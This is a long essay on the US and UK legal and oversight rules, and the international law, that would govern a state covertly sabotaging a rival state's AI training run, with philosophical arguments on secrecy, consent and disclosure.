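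In extraordinary circumstances that affect vital national interests, the president can limit the finding to eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight: the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, and the leaders of both parties in each chamber. The president can also report after the operation has begun, but must explain the delay and report "in a timely fashion", which the statute doesn't define in days.

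Congress tightened these rules in 2010. When only the eight leaders see a finding, the president must give written reasons, tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists, and describe it to them in general terms. After 180 days, the president must either show the finding to both full committees or send the leaders a new statement of reasons. The statute does not limit how often the president can renew the restriction.

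Pozen's "Deep Secrecy" measures the depth of a secret by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. The 2010 changes make a restricted finding shallower, because ordinary committee members at least know that there is something to ask about. But the eight leaders are poorly placed to judge whether an attack on State B makes sense, because they are busy politicians who may have nobody to consult about training runs. Senator Jay Rockefeller raised this problem in 2003, after a restricted briefing on a secret surveillance program. He told Vice President Cheney in a handwritten letter that he could not fully evaluate the program, let alone endorse it, because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer.

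Under the U.S. Code, an intelligence activity can begin without the approval of the congressional intelligence committees, even if they are well informed about it. Members can object privately, and presidents sometimes have reason to listen because they need those members' votes on other matters. Congress can also bar the agencies from spending money on an activity by refusing to fund it. But that takes a vote of both houses, most of whose members would not know about the operation, and the attack on State B might be over before they could vote.

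The system also depends on the president obeying it. In the early 1980s, the Senate committee relied partly on an informal agreement with William Casey, the head of the CIA, about what he would report. In a 1986 addendum, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Casey promised to notify the committee before an operation already under way supplied significant military equipment for the first time. The two sides reportedly signed the addendum several months after President Reagan had approved a finding for secret missile transfers to Iran. Congress learned about the missiles from the press that November, and enacted the present rules on findings in 1991.

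Since 2014 the president has also had to prepare a written plan for responding if a type of activity used in a covert action becomes public without permission. This is close to what Goldsmith and Schakowsky wanted, but the law does not require the plan to contain an honest explanation, and the government does not have to use it if nothing leaks.

### The military route

The definition of covert action excludes "traditional military activities". *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) describes these as activities under a military chain of command, in a current or expected conflict where the United States publicly acknowledges its overall role. A single operation within the conflict can still be secret. It is doubtful that a peacetime attack on State B would qualify, since it would not be part of an acknowledged conflict.

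Congress has passed a statute that classifies clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. This includes operations in places where there is no fighting, such as those meant to deter it. If military hackers corrupted State B's training data, the president might therefore not need to issue a finding, and the intelligence committees might not be notified.

Other members of Congress would still hear about an attack by the military. The armed services committees oversee traditional military activities however secret they are, according to DeVine, and the secretary of defense must brief the defense committees on military cyber operations. A separate rule in the U.S. Code requires the secretary to give notice of sensitive military cyber operations, including offensive ones, within 48 hours after they occur, but it exempts covert action. So Congress would usually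 learn about a CIA attack beforehand, when an objection might still prevent a mistake, but it might learn about the same attack by the military only afterward.

Lawyers have long argued about which set of rules should apply. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2024) cites Laura West's view that cyberspace operations "most often require covert action", and work on the rivalry between agencies over who should run them. The president can therefore choose between two kinds of oversight by choosing which agency carries out the attack.

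| Check | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding | Covert action that the president has not approved | An attack that the president approves on weak evidence |
| Notice to both committees | A plan that the president drops when members object | A plan that the president insists on |
| Notice to eight leaders | A plan that party leaders can see is reckless | A plan whose flaws only an expert would notice |
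| Control of money | A long campaign, if both houses refuse to pay for it | A short attack that ends before a vote |
| Notice of military cyber operations | Further attacks of the same kind | The first attack, if notice comes afterwards |

### Which rules would cover an attack on an AI project

How officials classified an attack on State B would depend partly on its purpose. Activities meant mainly to collect intelligence are not covert action, so the CIA could break into State B's computers to watch a training run without a presidential finding. It would need a finding before using the same access to corrupt the run. But an outsider would find it hard to tell when the purpose changed, since the agency might have planned sabotage from the start.

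A president might also sign one broad finding that authorizes slowing down dangerous foreign AI projects, then use it for several attacks. Even then, the law requires the president to notify Congress of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. In deciding what is significant, the president must consider, among other things, the risk to life, the cost, and whether disclosure would foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic relations. Disclosing the sabotage of a rival's leading AI project would plainly risk such damage, so the president should notify Congress of each attack, but it is the president who decides whether an attack is significant.

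The statute also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. The CIA could not lawfully plant a story in American newspapers claiming that State B's engineers had ruined their own run. The ban would not stop a president from exaggerating State B's progress in an ordinary speech to win support for a sabotage policy.

In October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, whose members work on both sides of the division between intelligence and the military. A few days earlier, an order described in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) had replaced the official term "Artificial Intelligence". The force coordinates federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence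 director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office.

The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no details of the force's powers or who would oversee it. The force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for its work. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) says that the force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) adds that Michael will build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents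 to the government, and that the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

These tasks concern American companies, and the published accounts don't describe any role for the force in covert action. If it did take part, the existing statute would still apply. Only the president could approve the action, and the finding would have to name any agency or other government body with a significant role. As director of national intelligence, Clayton would also have to keep the intelligence committees informed about the action.

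### How Britain does it

Britain relies more on ministers and less on advance notice to legislators. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a secretary of state can authorize acts abroad that would otherwise be crimes or civil wrongs under British law. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for the agency's work and that their likely consequences are reasonable. An authorization lasts six months unless the minister renews it. A commissioner who is a current or former senior judge reviews the use of this power.

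Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has no general right to be told of an operation beforehand. Since 2013 it has been able to examine a particular operation on its own initiative only if the prime minister agrees that the operation is over and is of significant national interest. A British minister planning to sabotage State B would have to consider whether the consequences were reasonable, which the American statute does not require of a president. American legislators, however, would usually have a chance to object before the attack.

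### Colby and Beitz on constitutional procedure

Colby, who ran the CIA in the mid-1970s when Congress investigated its abuses, still thought a constitutional process could make covert action acceptable in a democracy. Beitz (1989) was much less confident. In *Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem*, written after the scandals of the 1970s and 1980s, he thought the crucial issue was whether "any form of accountability is likely to be sufficient" to control the unauthorized use of executive power. He also quoted the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976, which saw a "basic tension—if not incompatibility" between covert operations and the demands of a constitutional system.

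Beitz and Colby disagree partly about what "self-defense" means. Beitz complains that Colby interpreted his own test of self-defense in an "extremely elastic" way. Legislators can check a president's case against a standard only if the standard rules some actions out. If self-defense covers any future loss of advantage, State A's attack qualifies as soon as State B looks likely to build a better model, and legislators who review the case carefully will still find that it meets the standard.

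The American statute gives each of them some support. It has made unauthorized covert action riskier for officials, as Colby would hope, by requiring a written decision and naming the people who must be told of it. But a president who follows every step can still lawfully attack State B on a guess, so Beitz's worry about *unauthorized* power covers only part of the problem.

### Can citizens rule through secrets they entrust to others?

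A more ambitious defense holds that covert action can be a form of self-rule. McCabe (2021), in *National Security, Self‑rule, and Democratic Action*, contrasts two ways citizens might govern themselves. In the first, which he associates with Rousseau, officials act as direct extensions of the citizens' will, so they must be as open as possible. In the second, "entrusted authority", citizens elect people to make some decisions for them and periodically judge those people.

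McCabe argues that a woman who follows a trusted friend's advice in some part of her life still governs that life, as long as she can stop whenever she likes. A community can likewise hand over certain decisions and still govern itself. He adds that much authorization is tacit. For example, someone who asks a mechanic to repair an engine has also authorized him to unlock the car and turn the key. Every state has national security as a goal, McCabe argues, and pursuing it sometimes requires hiding things from enemies, so citizens may do better in that area by entrusting decisions to others than by trying to direct them.

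He extends the argument to deception, with help from the political theorist Glen Newey. If citizens authorize an end that officials can achieve only by lying, then respecting the citizens' will may require the lie. McCabe sees that this could excuse almost anything, so he allows a government to deceive its citizens only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The action substantially advances an important goal.
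2. The deception is vital to its success.
3. Citizens have not shown clear opposition to such actions.
4. The action is not wrong in itself.

State A might meet the first condition if its fears about State B were well founded. The second would justify silence during the attack but is harder to meet afterward. McCabe suggests that a government usually aims to deceive its enemies, and that its own citizens' false beliefs are a side effect. That describes State A only while State B is fooled. If State B knows who attacked it and State A still says nothing, State A is mostly keeping its own citizens in ignorance. State A could answer that its silence lets State B avoid retaliating, but that excuses silence only while there is a risk of retaliation.

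McCabe himself raises an obvious objection to the third condition, that citizens cannot oppose what they have never heard of. He replies that when officials depart far from what citizens want, enough will come out through leaks, journalists, informed legislators and reports from the people affected. This is plausible for a secret prison, whose inmates may eventually talk. It is much less plausible for a sabotaged training run, because State B's engineers may think that a chip broke. State A's citizens would then learn of the sabotage only if somebody inside their government spoke up, and that person might go to prison for it.

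McCabe also rejects exaggeration by officials who think the public is too complacent about a threat. He argues that such officials give citizens a new goal instead of serving one they already have, though he admits that his argument needs more work. The distinction is hard to apply to AI. Most people want to be safe from dangerous systems, so an official who exaggerated the danger from State B could say that he was serving this wish, even though he would be inventing the belief that connects the wish to the attack.

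McCabe worries most that entrusted authority lets citizens enjoy the benefits of what their government does in secret without feeling responsible for it. State A's citizens might keep their lead in AI, and the jobs that come with it, without ever having to ask how they kept it. He calls this a moral hazard and suggests that constitutions should rule out some actions before anyone is tempted by them.

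At most, the argument establishes what State A's leaders may hide from the people who elected them. In McCabe's example, the mechanic may open the car because its owner asked him to, but State B's developers have made no such request of State A.

### Appeals to necessity

Leaders who defend secret action usually say they had no choice. They may mean that the sabotage was necessary to stop State B or that secrecy was necessary for the sabotage to work, and each claim needs its own evidence. Even if State A shows that an announced attack would have failed, it has not shown that it had to attack, because State B might have accepted inspection if offered it.

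Secrecy also makes alternatives harder to find. The officials who know about a covert plan are mainly those who carry out such plans. A diplomat who has heard that State B's government is nervous about its own project might suggest a joint limit, but nobody will ask her if she lacks the clearance. The president may sincerely believe that sabotage is the only option because it is the only one that the officials consulted have studied.

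State A acts before the danger is imminent, so it has time to consult more widely. Even if a leader cannot wait and has to act without asking, that necessity does not justify refusing to explain himself a year later.

### Why approval of results is not consent

If voters learned that State A's attack had worked, many might be pleased. A pollster could measure this with a survey experiment that randomly assigns people to read different versions of the same story. Each version would say that the government had sabotaged a foreign laboratory either secretly or openly, and that the attack had either succeeded or failed. Comparing the answers would show how much people minded the secrecy and how much they cared about success.

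A president could use such an experiment to learn how voters would probably react if the attack were exposed, but not to show that they had agreed to it. Consent has to come from someone who could have refused, and voters hear of the operation only after it is over. Survey respondents also know how the operation turned out, while the president had to decide when it could still have failed or started a war, so they can approve of the result without having agreed to the risk.

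Voters also see a biased sample of covert operations. Suppose a government carries out ten secret attacks, of which four succeed and six fail. Officials boast about three of the successes, and one failure leaks. The public would see three successes in four attempts and conclude that sabotage works 75 percent of the time, when the true figure is 40 percent. Their sincere approval would rest on evidence the government had selected.

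Silence is not a good sign of consent either. McCabe points out that citizens who take little part in politics may be content to leave matters to their leaders, or may have given up in disillusionment. Polling citizens beforehand on whether the government should ever sabotage foreign AI projects would come closer to consent, especially after a real public debate. Even then, a majority in State A could consent only to the risks that fall on itself.

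### Committees, dates and inquiries

The easiest reform would be to strengthen the cleared committees. Congress could require a finding to include the evidence that a foreign AI project is dangerous, the alternatives officials had considered, and the longest delay they meant to cause. It could apply the same rule to military hackers, so that a president could not avoid it by assigning the attack to the military. Each of the eight congressional leaders could also have one cleared technical adviser. Eight more people would then know the secret, and they could tell the leaders whether the evidence about a training run made sense.

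Congress could also let the committees delay an attack. If a majority of either committee objected, the president might have to wait thirty days and reply in writing, except when the danger was imminent. The main objection is that a committee controlled by the president's party would seldom use the power, while one controlled by the opposition might use it too often. Legislators who hear many secrets can also come to think like the officials who brief them.

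None of this would inform the public. The 180-day rule concerns only who in Congress can see a finding, and the statute sets no date for showing it to anyone else. A fixed date for publishing the reasons should come early enough for voters to punish the party responsible. A second-term American president cannot run again, however, so the penalty would fall on the president's party or reputation.

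Later inquiries can reveal more than either a committee or a published summary, because they can compare what officials said at the time with what happened. American law requires the president to record which members of Congress received a restricted finding and when, which would help an inquiry into State A's attack. Investigators could question the legislators who knew as well as the officials who acted, and a senator who had kept quiet could not easily claim ignorance. Somebody must still order the inquiry, so a publication date matters even if the published reasons are brief.

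### Dirty hands

Some philosophers would ask more of State A's leaders than a report. They draw on the problem of "dirty hands", which Michael Walzer put into its modern form in a 1973 essay and which concerns politicians who must do something wrong to prevent something worse. These philosophers hold that the good result does not cancel the wrong. A leader who sabotages State B to avert a catastrophe may have made the right choice and still owe State B something, so they think he should admit what he did, give his reasons and accept some penalty.

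Requiring leaders to confess covert acts afterward answers Sidgwick's argument better than a ban on secrecy would, because it allows that a hidden act may sometimes be best but does not let the leader keep it hidden for good. It also suits cases in which citizens cannot approve an attack in advance. McCabe observes that prior approval of deception has to be very general for the deception to work, which leaves officials wide discretion. A confession can be specific because the operation is over by then.

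A leader can satisfy the demand for a confession without risking anything. A retired president may write in his memoirs that he agonized over sabotaging State B's laboratory, and the story may even improve his reputation. A serious confession would come while he could still lose something by it, and would include the facts that make him look worse, such as a warning from his own analysts that the project was probably harmless. It would also have to reach State B's developers, and might come with payment for the four months they lost.

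Leaders may refuse to confess if they expect prosecution or retaliation, and a rule that punished every admission would encourage them to destroy the files. State A could reduce this risk by punishing concealment more severely than a disclosed mistake. But it could not promise its leaders safety from State B, whose courts and government would decide for themselves how to respond to the confession.

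## What international law requires a state to say openly

If State A's leaders confessed, State B could demand a legal justification as well as an apology. International law does not generally require states to explain themselves, but a state that relies on certain defenses has to report what it did or give notice beforehand. These duties require a limited form of actual publicity. A state can break one of them without losing its defense, so State A's lawyers would have to ask two separate questions: whether the sabotage was lawful, and whether State A had lost a defense by staying silent.

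### Does the sabotage need a defense?

State A needs a defense only if it has broken a rule. In *“Attacking” Big Data*, Corn and Jensen (2023), both American law professors, considered whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a summary of their chapter, they say they are not advocating such attacks.

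The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, but Corn and Jensen think that poisoning training data would probably not count as force. Another rule forbids intervention, which means coercing another state in matters it has the right to decide for itself. They argue that coercion depends on the outcome the attacker intends, so corrupting the data might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. They conclude that a carefully designed operation might break neither rule, and that no rule forbids cyber sabotage as such, just as none forbids espionage.

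This conclusion helps State A less than it first appears to. State A attacks to override State B's decision about what to build, and Corn and Jensen say that this kind of purpose could make an operation coercive. State A might reply that it put no pressure on State B, since State B never knew about the attack. But a state can lose a choice without knowing who took it away, so the sabotage may be unlawful intervention even though it injured nobody.

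Governments also disagree about whether the break-in itself violates international law. According to Lawfare, France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access to another state's computer infrastructure is a violation, whatever its effects. Britain does not recognize such a separate rule. State A would therefore need a legal defense as soon as its hackers got in on the French view, but on the British view only if the operation amounted to intervention or force, as blowing up a data center almost certainly would.

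### Reporting self-defense

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and requires it to report its measures immediately to the Security Council. *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions* (Green, 2015) explains that the drafters saw self-defense as a stopgap until the Council could take over. A report would help the Council act and judge whether the self-defense claim was valid, and would also put the claim before other states. Article 51 doesn't specify what a report must contain, and the French text requires only bringing the measures to the Council's notice, so a short letter is enough.

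The leading case on a state's failure to report self-defense measures to the UN Security Council is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). In the early 1980s the United States secretly armed rebels in Nicaragua and mined the country's harbors. It claimed to be defending El Salvador and other neighbors, but it never reported these measures to the Council. The court rejected the claim of self-defense, mainly because it found no armed attack that could justify the American actions.

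An American reservation prevented the Court from applying the Charter directly, so it applied customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from states' accepted practice. It held that customary law does not make a report a condition of lawful self-defense. But a court may treat a missing report as evidence that the state did not believe its claim of self-defense. According to Green, most scholars agree that a missing report does not defeat the claim, because otherwise an aggressor would benefit whenever its victim failed to report.

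The Court was stricter about the mines, holding that the United States had committed a separate breach by failing to disclose their existence and location, since peaceful ships could hit them. This duty to warn came from the danger to outsiders and had nothing to do with justifying the operation. The Court was applying rules about the sea, but by analogy, State A would have a strong reason to warn others if it had left a hidden fault in a model that hospitals might later use.

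Judge Stephen Schwebel, the American on the Court, dissented. Because a state cannot act covertly and also report its action officially, he objected that giving weight to a missing report would leave aggressors, but not their victims, free to act covertly. He called this "a bizarre result". Some scholars accept that consequence and argue that the duty to report makes all covert self-defense unlawful. Green replies that this cannot follow if failing to report does not make self-defense unlawful. Green is right about the logic, but a state that stays silent still gives up useful evidence of its good faith.

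In practice, the duty to report is weak. Green counted 97 reports that states sent between 1998 and 2013, leaving out 103 repetitive ones from Iraq. Only six of the 97 came from the Council's five permanent members, and none came from China. Most reports were cursory, and neither the Council nor the courts made much use of them. Green thinks states may have good reasons for saying little, since a detailed report can reveal their methods to an enemy or inflame a dispute.

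Even a brief report to the Security Council gives other states a claim to dispute. Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* describes the letter that the United States sent after bombing Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. In it, the United States said that it had acted to defend itself and Israel, and that peaceful measures "were exhausted". Anyone who doubted that peaceful measures had been exhausted could check the claim against the history of the negotiations. A month earlier, India had struck targets in Pakistan and publicly used the language of self-defense, but it did not send the Council a report.

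Such a letter would not solve State A's legal problem. Many governments hold that a state may defend itself only after an armed attack has occurred, while the United States and some of its allies also accept self-defense against an imminent attack. State B has not attacked anyone and is not about to. Corn and Jensen think it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would amount to an imminent armed attack. State A therefore loses nothing under Article 51 by staying silent, because it has no claim of self-defense.

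### Notice before countermeasures

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take because another state has broken an obligation owed to it. If State B illegally seized State A's ships, for example, State A might suspend a trade agreement until State B returned them. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*.

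Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, explains how the conditions on countermeasures apply to cyber operations. The injured state must aim to make the other state comply or repair the damage, not to punish it. It may not use force, its response must be proportionate, and it should choose a measure with reversible effects if an effective one is available. It may respond only after a breach has occurred.

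State A fails this last condition because building a powerful AI model does not in itself break international law. Corn and Jensen reach the same conclusion about most Chinese research on AI. A sincere belief that State B had broken a rule would not be enough either. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, notes that a state that takes countermeasures because of an unfounded belief in a breach may itself be responsible for a wrongful act.

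State A's position would improve if the two states had signed a treaty limiting training runs and State B had exceeded the limit. Before taking countermeasures, State A would then have to call on State B to comply, notify it of the decision to take them, and offer to negotiate. The Articles let a state skip the notice and the offer when it urgently needs countermeasures to preserve its rights, but it must still call for compliance first.

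Several governments want more freedom than this in cyberspace, and have published their reasons.

| Government | Position on warning the other state | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | The injured state must demand compliance, and must give notice except in urgent cases | Cyber Policy Portal |
| Austria | The same, though it says only that notice "may not" be necessary in urgent cases | CCDCOE |
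| Canada | States still need to define the scope of notification | CCDCOE |
| Israel | There is no absolute duty to give notice of a cyber countermeasure | Cyber Policy Portal |
| Britain | Neither the demand nor the notice is always obligatory, particularly in response to covert intrusion or where the countermeasure itself depends on covert capabilities | Cyber Policy Portal |
| United States, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica | Even the demand may be unnecessary in exceptional, urgent cases | Dias |

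Britain's attorney general explained the country's view in a 2018 speech, reproduced by CCDCOE, saying that international law could not rightly force a state to "expose highly sensitive capabilities" in order to defend itself. Israel argues that a state that gives notice of a trade measure can still carry it out if the other side refuses to comply, whereas a state that gives notice of a cyber operation may find that the other side has blocked its access before it can act.

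Dias accepts these concerns about notice. She would let a state omit notice where giving it would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure, as long as the two sides could still settle the dispute peacefully afterward. But she thinks the demand is still obligatory and not much of a burden. It needs no special form, an earlier public protest can be enough, and in an emergency the injured state can act immediately after making it. She also cites a 1992 survey for the Commission, which found that states had made a demand first in the overwhelming majority of recorded incidents, even in urgent cases.

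Dias has the better argument about State A. State A can demand that State B bring its training run within the treaty limit without revealing a date, software flaw or spy. State B may not know that it has exceeded the limit, or may have evidence that it has not. Training runs last weeks or months, so State A would usually have time to ask. State B might respond by searching its computers for intruders, but it would also have a chance to comply, and compliance is the only legitimate aim of a countermeasure.

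The case for secrecy is stronger when the countermeasure can end the breach by itself. If State B's hackers were attacking State A's hospitals, State A could secretly disable the server they were using, and the attack would stop whether or not State B knew why. Secretly sabotaging an unlawful training run might also stop that run, but State B could start another without learning what State A objected to.

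Of the defenses considered here, countermeasures are the one a state is most likely to lose by staying silent. If State B had broken a treaty and State A sabotaged State B's AI project without first demanding compliance, the sabotage would not be a valid countermeasure on Dias's reading, even if it was otherwise proportionate. On Britain's reading, it might still be valid.

State A would have a weaker case if the breach had injured only State C. Delerue (2025), in *States’ Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, found that eleven states had taken positions on whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures in cyberspace. Only six of them clearly supported such countermeasures in some form.

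### Necessity

State A would most naturally plead necessity, because that plea does not require State B to have done anything wrong. Under Article 25 of the Commission's Articles, State A would have to show that the sabotage was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it did not seriously harm an essential interest of State B or of the international community. State A could not plead necessity if it had contributed to the situation, as it might have done by racing State B to build the same kind of system.

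Article 25 contains no duty to report or give notice. State A could say nothing for five years and plead necessity only when State B brought a claim. It would then have to admit the attack and describe the danger, because a court could not otherwise tell whether the conditions for necessity were met. If State A expects no claim, Article 25 gives it no reason to disclose anything.

The International Court of Justice examined the plea of necessity in a 1997 case about a dam project on the Danube. Hungary had agreed to build the dams with Czechoslovakia, then stopped work because it feared damage to the environment and drinking water. The Court held that a state is not the sole judge of whether necessity exists. A distant peril could count as imminent, but only if it was already certain and inevitable. The Court found that Hungary's fears were too uncertain and that it had other ways to deal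 with them. Hungary had at least stopped work openly and given its reasons, so Czechoslovakia could dispute them at the time.

State A would struggle to meet the same standard. Its leaders have a forecast about a model that does not yet exist, and experts might disagree about whether the model would be dangerous at all. If State A also never told State B about its fears or asked for an inspection before the attack, it could hardly prove that sabotage was the only way to prevent the danger. Silence after the attack would weaken the plea less, although witnesses might forget and officials might destroy records.

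Even if a state successfully pleads necessity, the Articles leave open whether it must compensate the other state for its material losses. State B could ask for the cost of the four-month delay, but only if it knew which state had caused it.

### What secret acts contribute to customary law

State A's lawyers might agree with Corn and Jensen that no rule forbids careful sabotage of an AI project. Other governments might disagree. Customary law normally settles such disputes as it develops over time. For it to develop, states must act in a certain way and believe that the law permits or requires them to do so. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn't Always Golden*, which examines claims that custom permits espionage, stresses that the practice must be widespread and representative.

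A secret attack is poor evidence of either state practice or the belief that the practice is lawful. Other governments can't count an act as practice if they have never heard of it, and a state that refuses to comment has not said that it believes it had a right to act. Other states' silence can't be treated as acceptance either, since they knew of nothing to protest against.

Alexandra Perina, a lawyer at the US State Department, studied this problem in "Black Holes and Open Secrets" (2015), which Anderson (2015) recommended to intelligence agency lawyers. Perina accepts that covert acts can be lawful and that states sometimes have legitimate reasons to hide them. But she argues that a state that stays silent about conduct it considers lawful loses the chance to strengthen or develop the relevant rule, and leaves that to others.

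Just Security's *The costs of covertness (international law edition)* reprints Perina's opening example, in which a strike in East Africa kills a man with ties to terrorists. Some reports blame the United States, whose officials will not comment, and others blame local rivals working for another government. Human rights groups and academics condemn the strike based on the few facts they have. Other governments do not know whether to protest, or whether someone might use the same undisclosed legal theory to justify a strike on their own territory.

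Stuxnet is a similar case. Corn and Jensen observe that many people consider it a use of force, but that no state has called it one. The suspected attackers have not offered a legal defense of the operation, and Iran has not formally accused them of using force. So although Stuxnet is the best-known act of cyber sabotage, it has done little to settle what the law allows.

### Does concealment honor the rule?

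A defender of secrecy could also use this argument. If State A knows that its sabotage is unlawful, it may do less harm to the law by hiding the attack than by carrying it out openly and claiming a right to it, because a hidden attack gives other states no precedent to cite. Perina herself suggests that a covert violation may damage a rule less than an overt one for this reason. The argument resembles Sidgwick's case for secret exceptions, but here the aim is to protect a legal rule.

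In *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020), the political scientist Michael Poznansky argues that American leaders who wanted to overthrow foreign governments tended to act covertly when they had no acceptable legal justification for acting openly. They feared that openly breaking the rule against intervention would make the United States look hypocritical and its commitments less credible. The Bay of Pigs invasion was covert, for example, but the United States openly invaded the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983, when it could offer at least some legal argument.

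If Poznansky is right, the law influenced how these leaders acted even when it did not stop them. But this shows only limited respect for the law. A burglar who works at night also takes the law into account, but only because he might be caught, and his victims lose as much as they would in daylight.

The Court's judgment in the Nicaragua case suggests that a state that appears to have broken a rule can still confirm it by appealing to an exception, whether or not the exception really applies. The appeal shows that the state accepts the rule. A silent state makes no such appeal, so if State A's attack remained completely hidden, it would neither weaken nor support the rule.

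Few operations stay that well hidden, and the argument from respect becomes much weaker once an attack is an open secret. Perina thinks that unacknowledged conduct weakens the law, because it makes others doubt whether the rules bind anyone and can eventually lead states to stop treating them as law. If governments came to believe that their rivals regularly sabotaged AI projects and never answered for it, State A would have set a precedent despite its secrecy, and governments would have little reason to regard the rule against intervention as a real limit.

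State A could avoid some of this harm without admitting to any attack. Britain and Israel published their views on covert countermeasures in general terms, which gave other governments a definite position to accept or reject. State A could publish its view of when, if ever, a state may sabotage a foreign AI project. It would then have to accept that State B could use the same view to justify an attack on State A.
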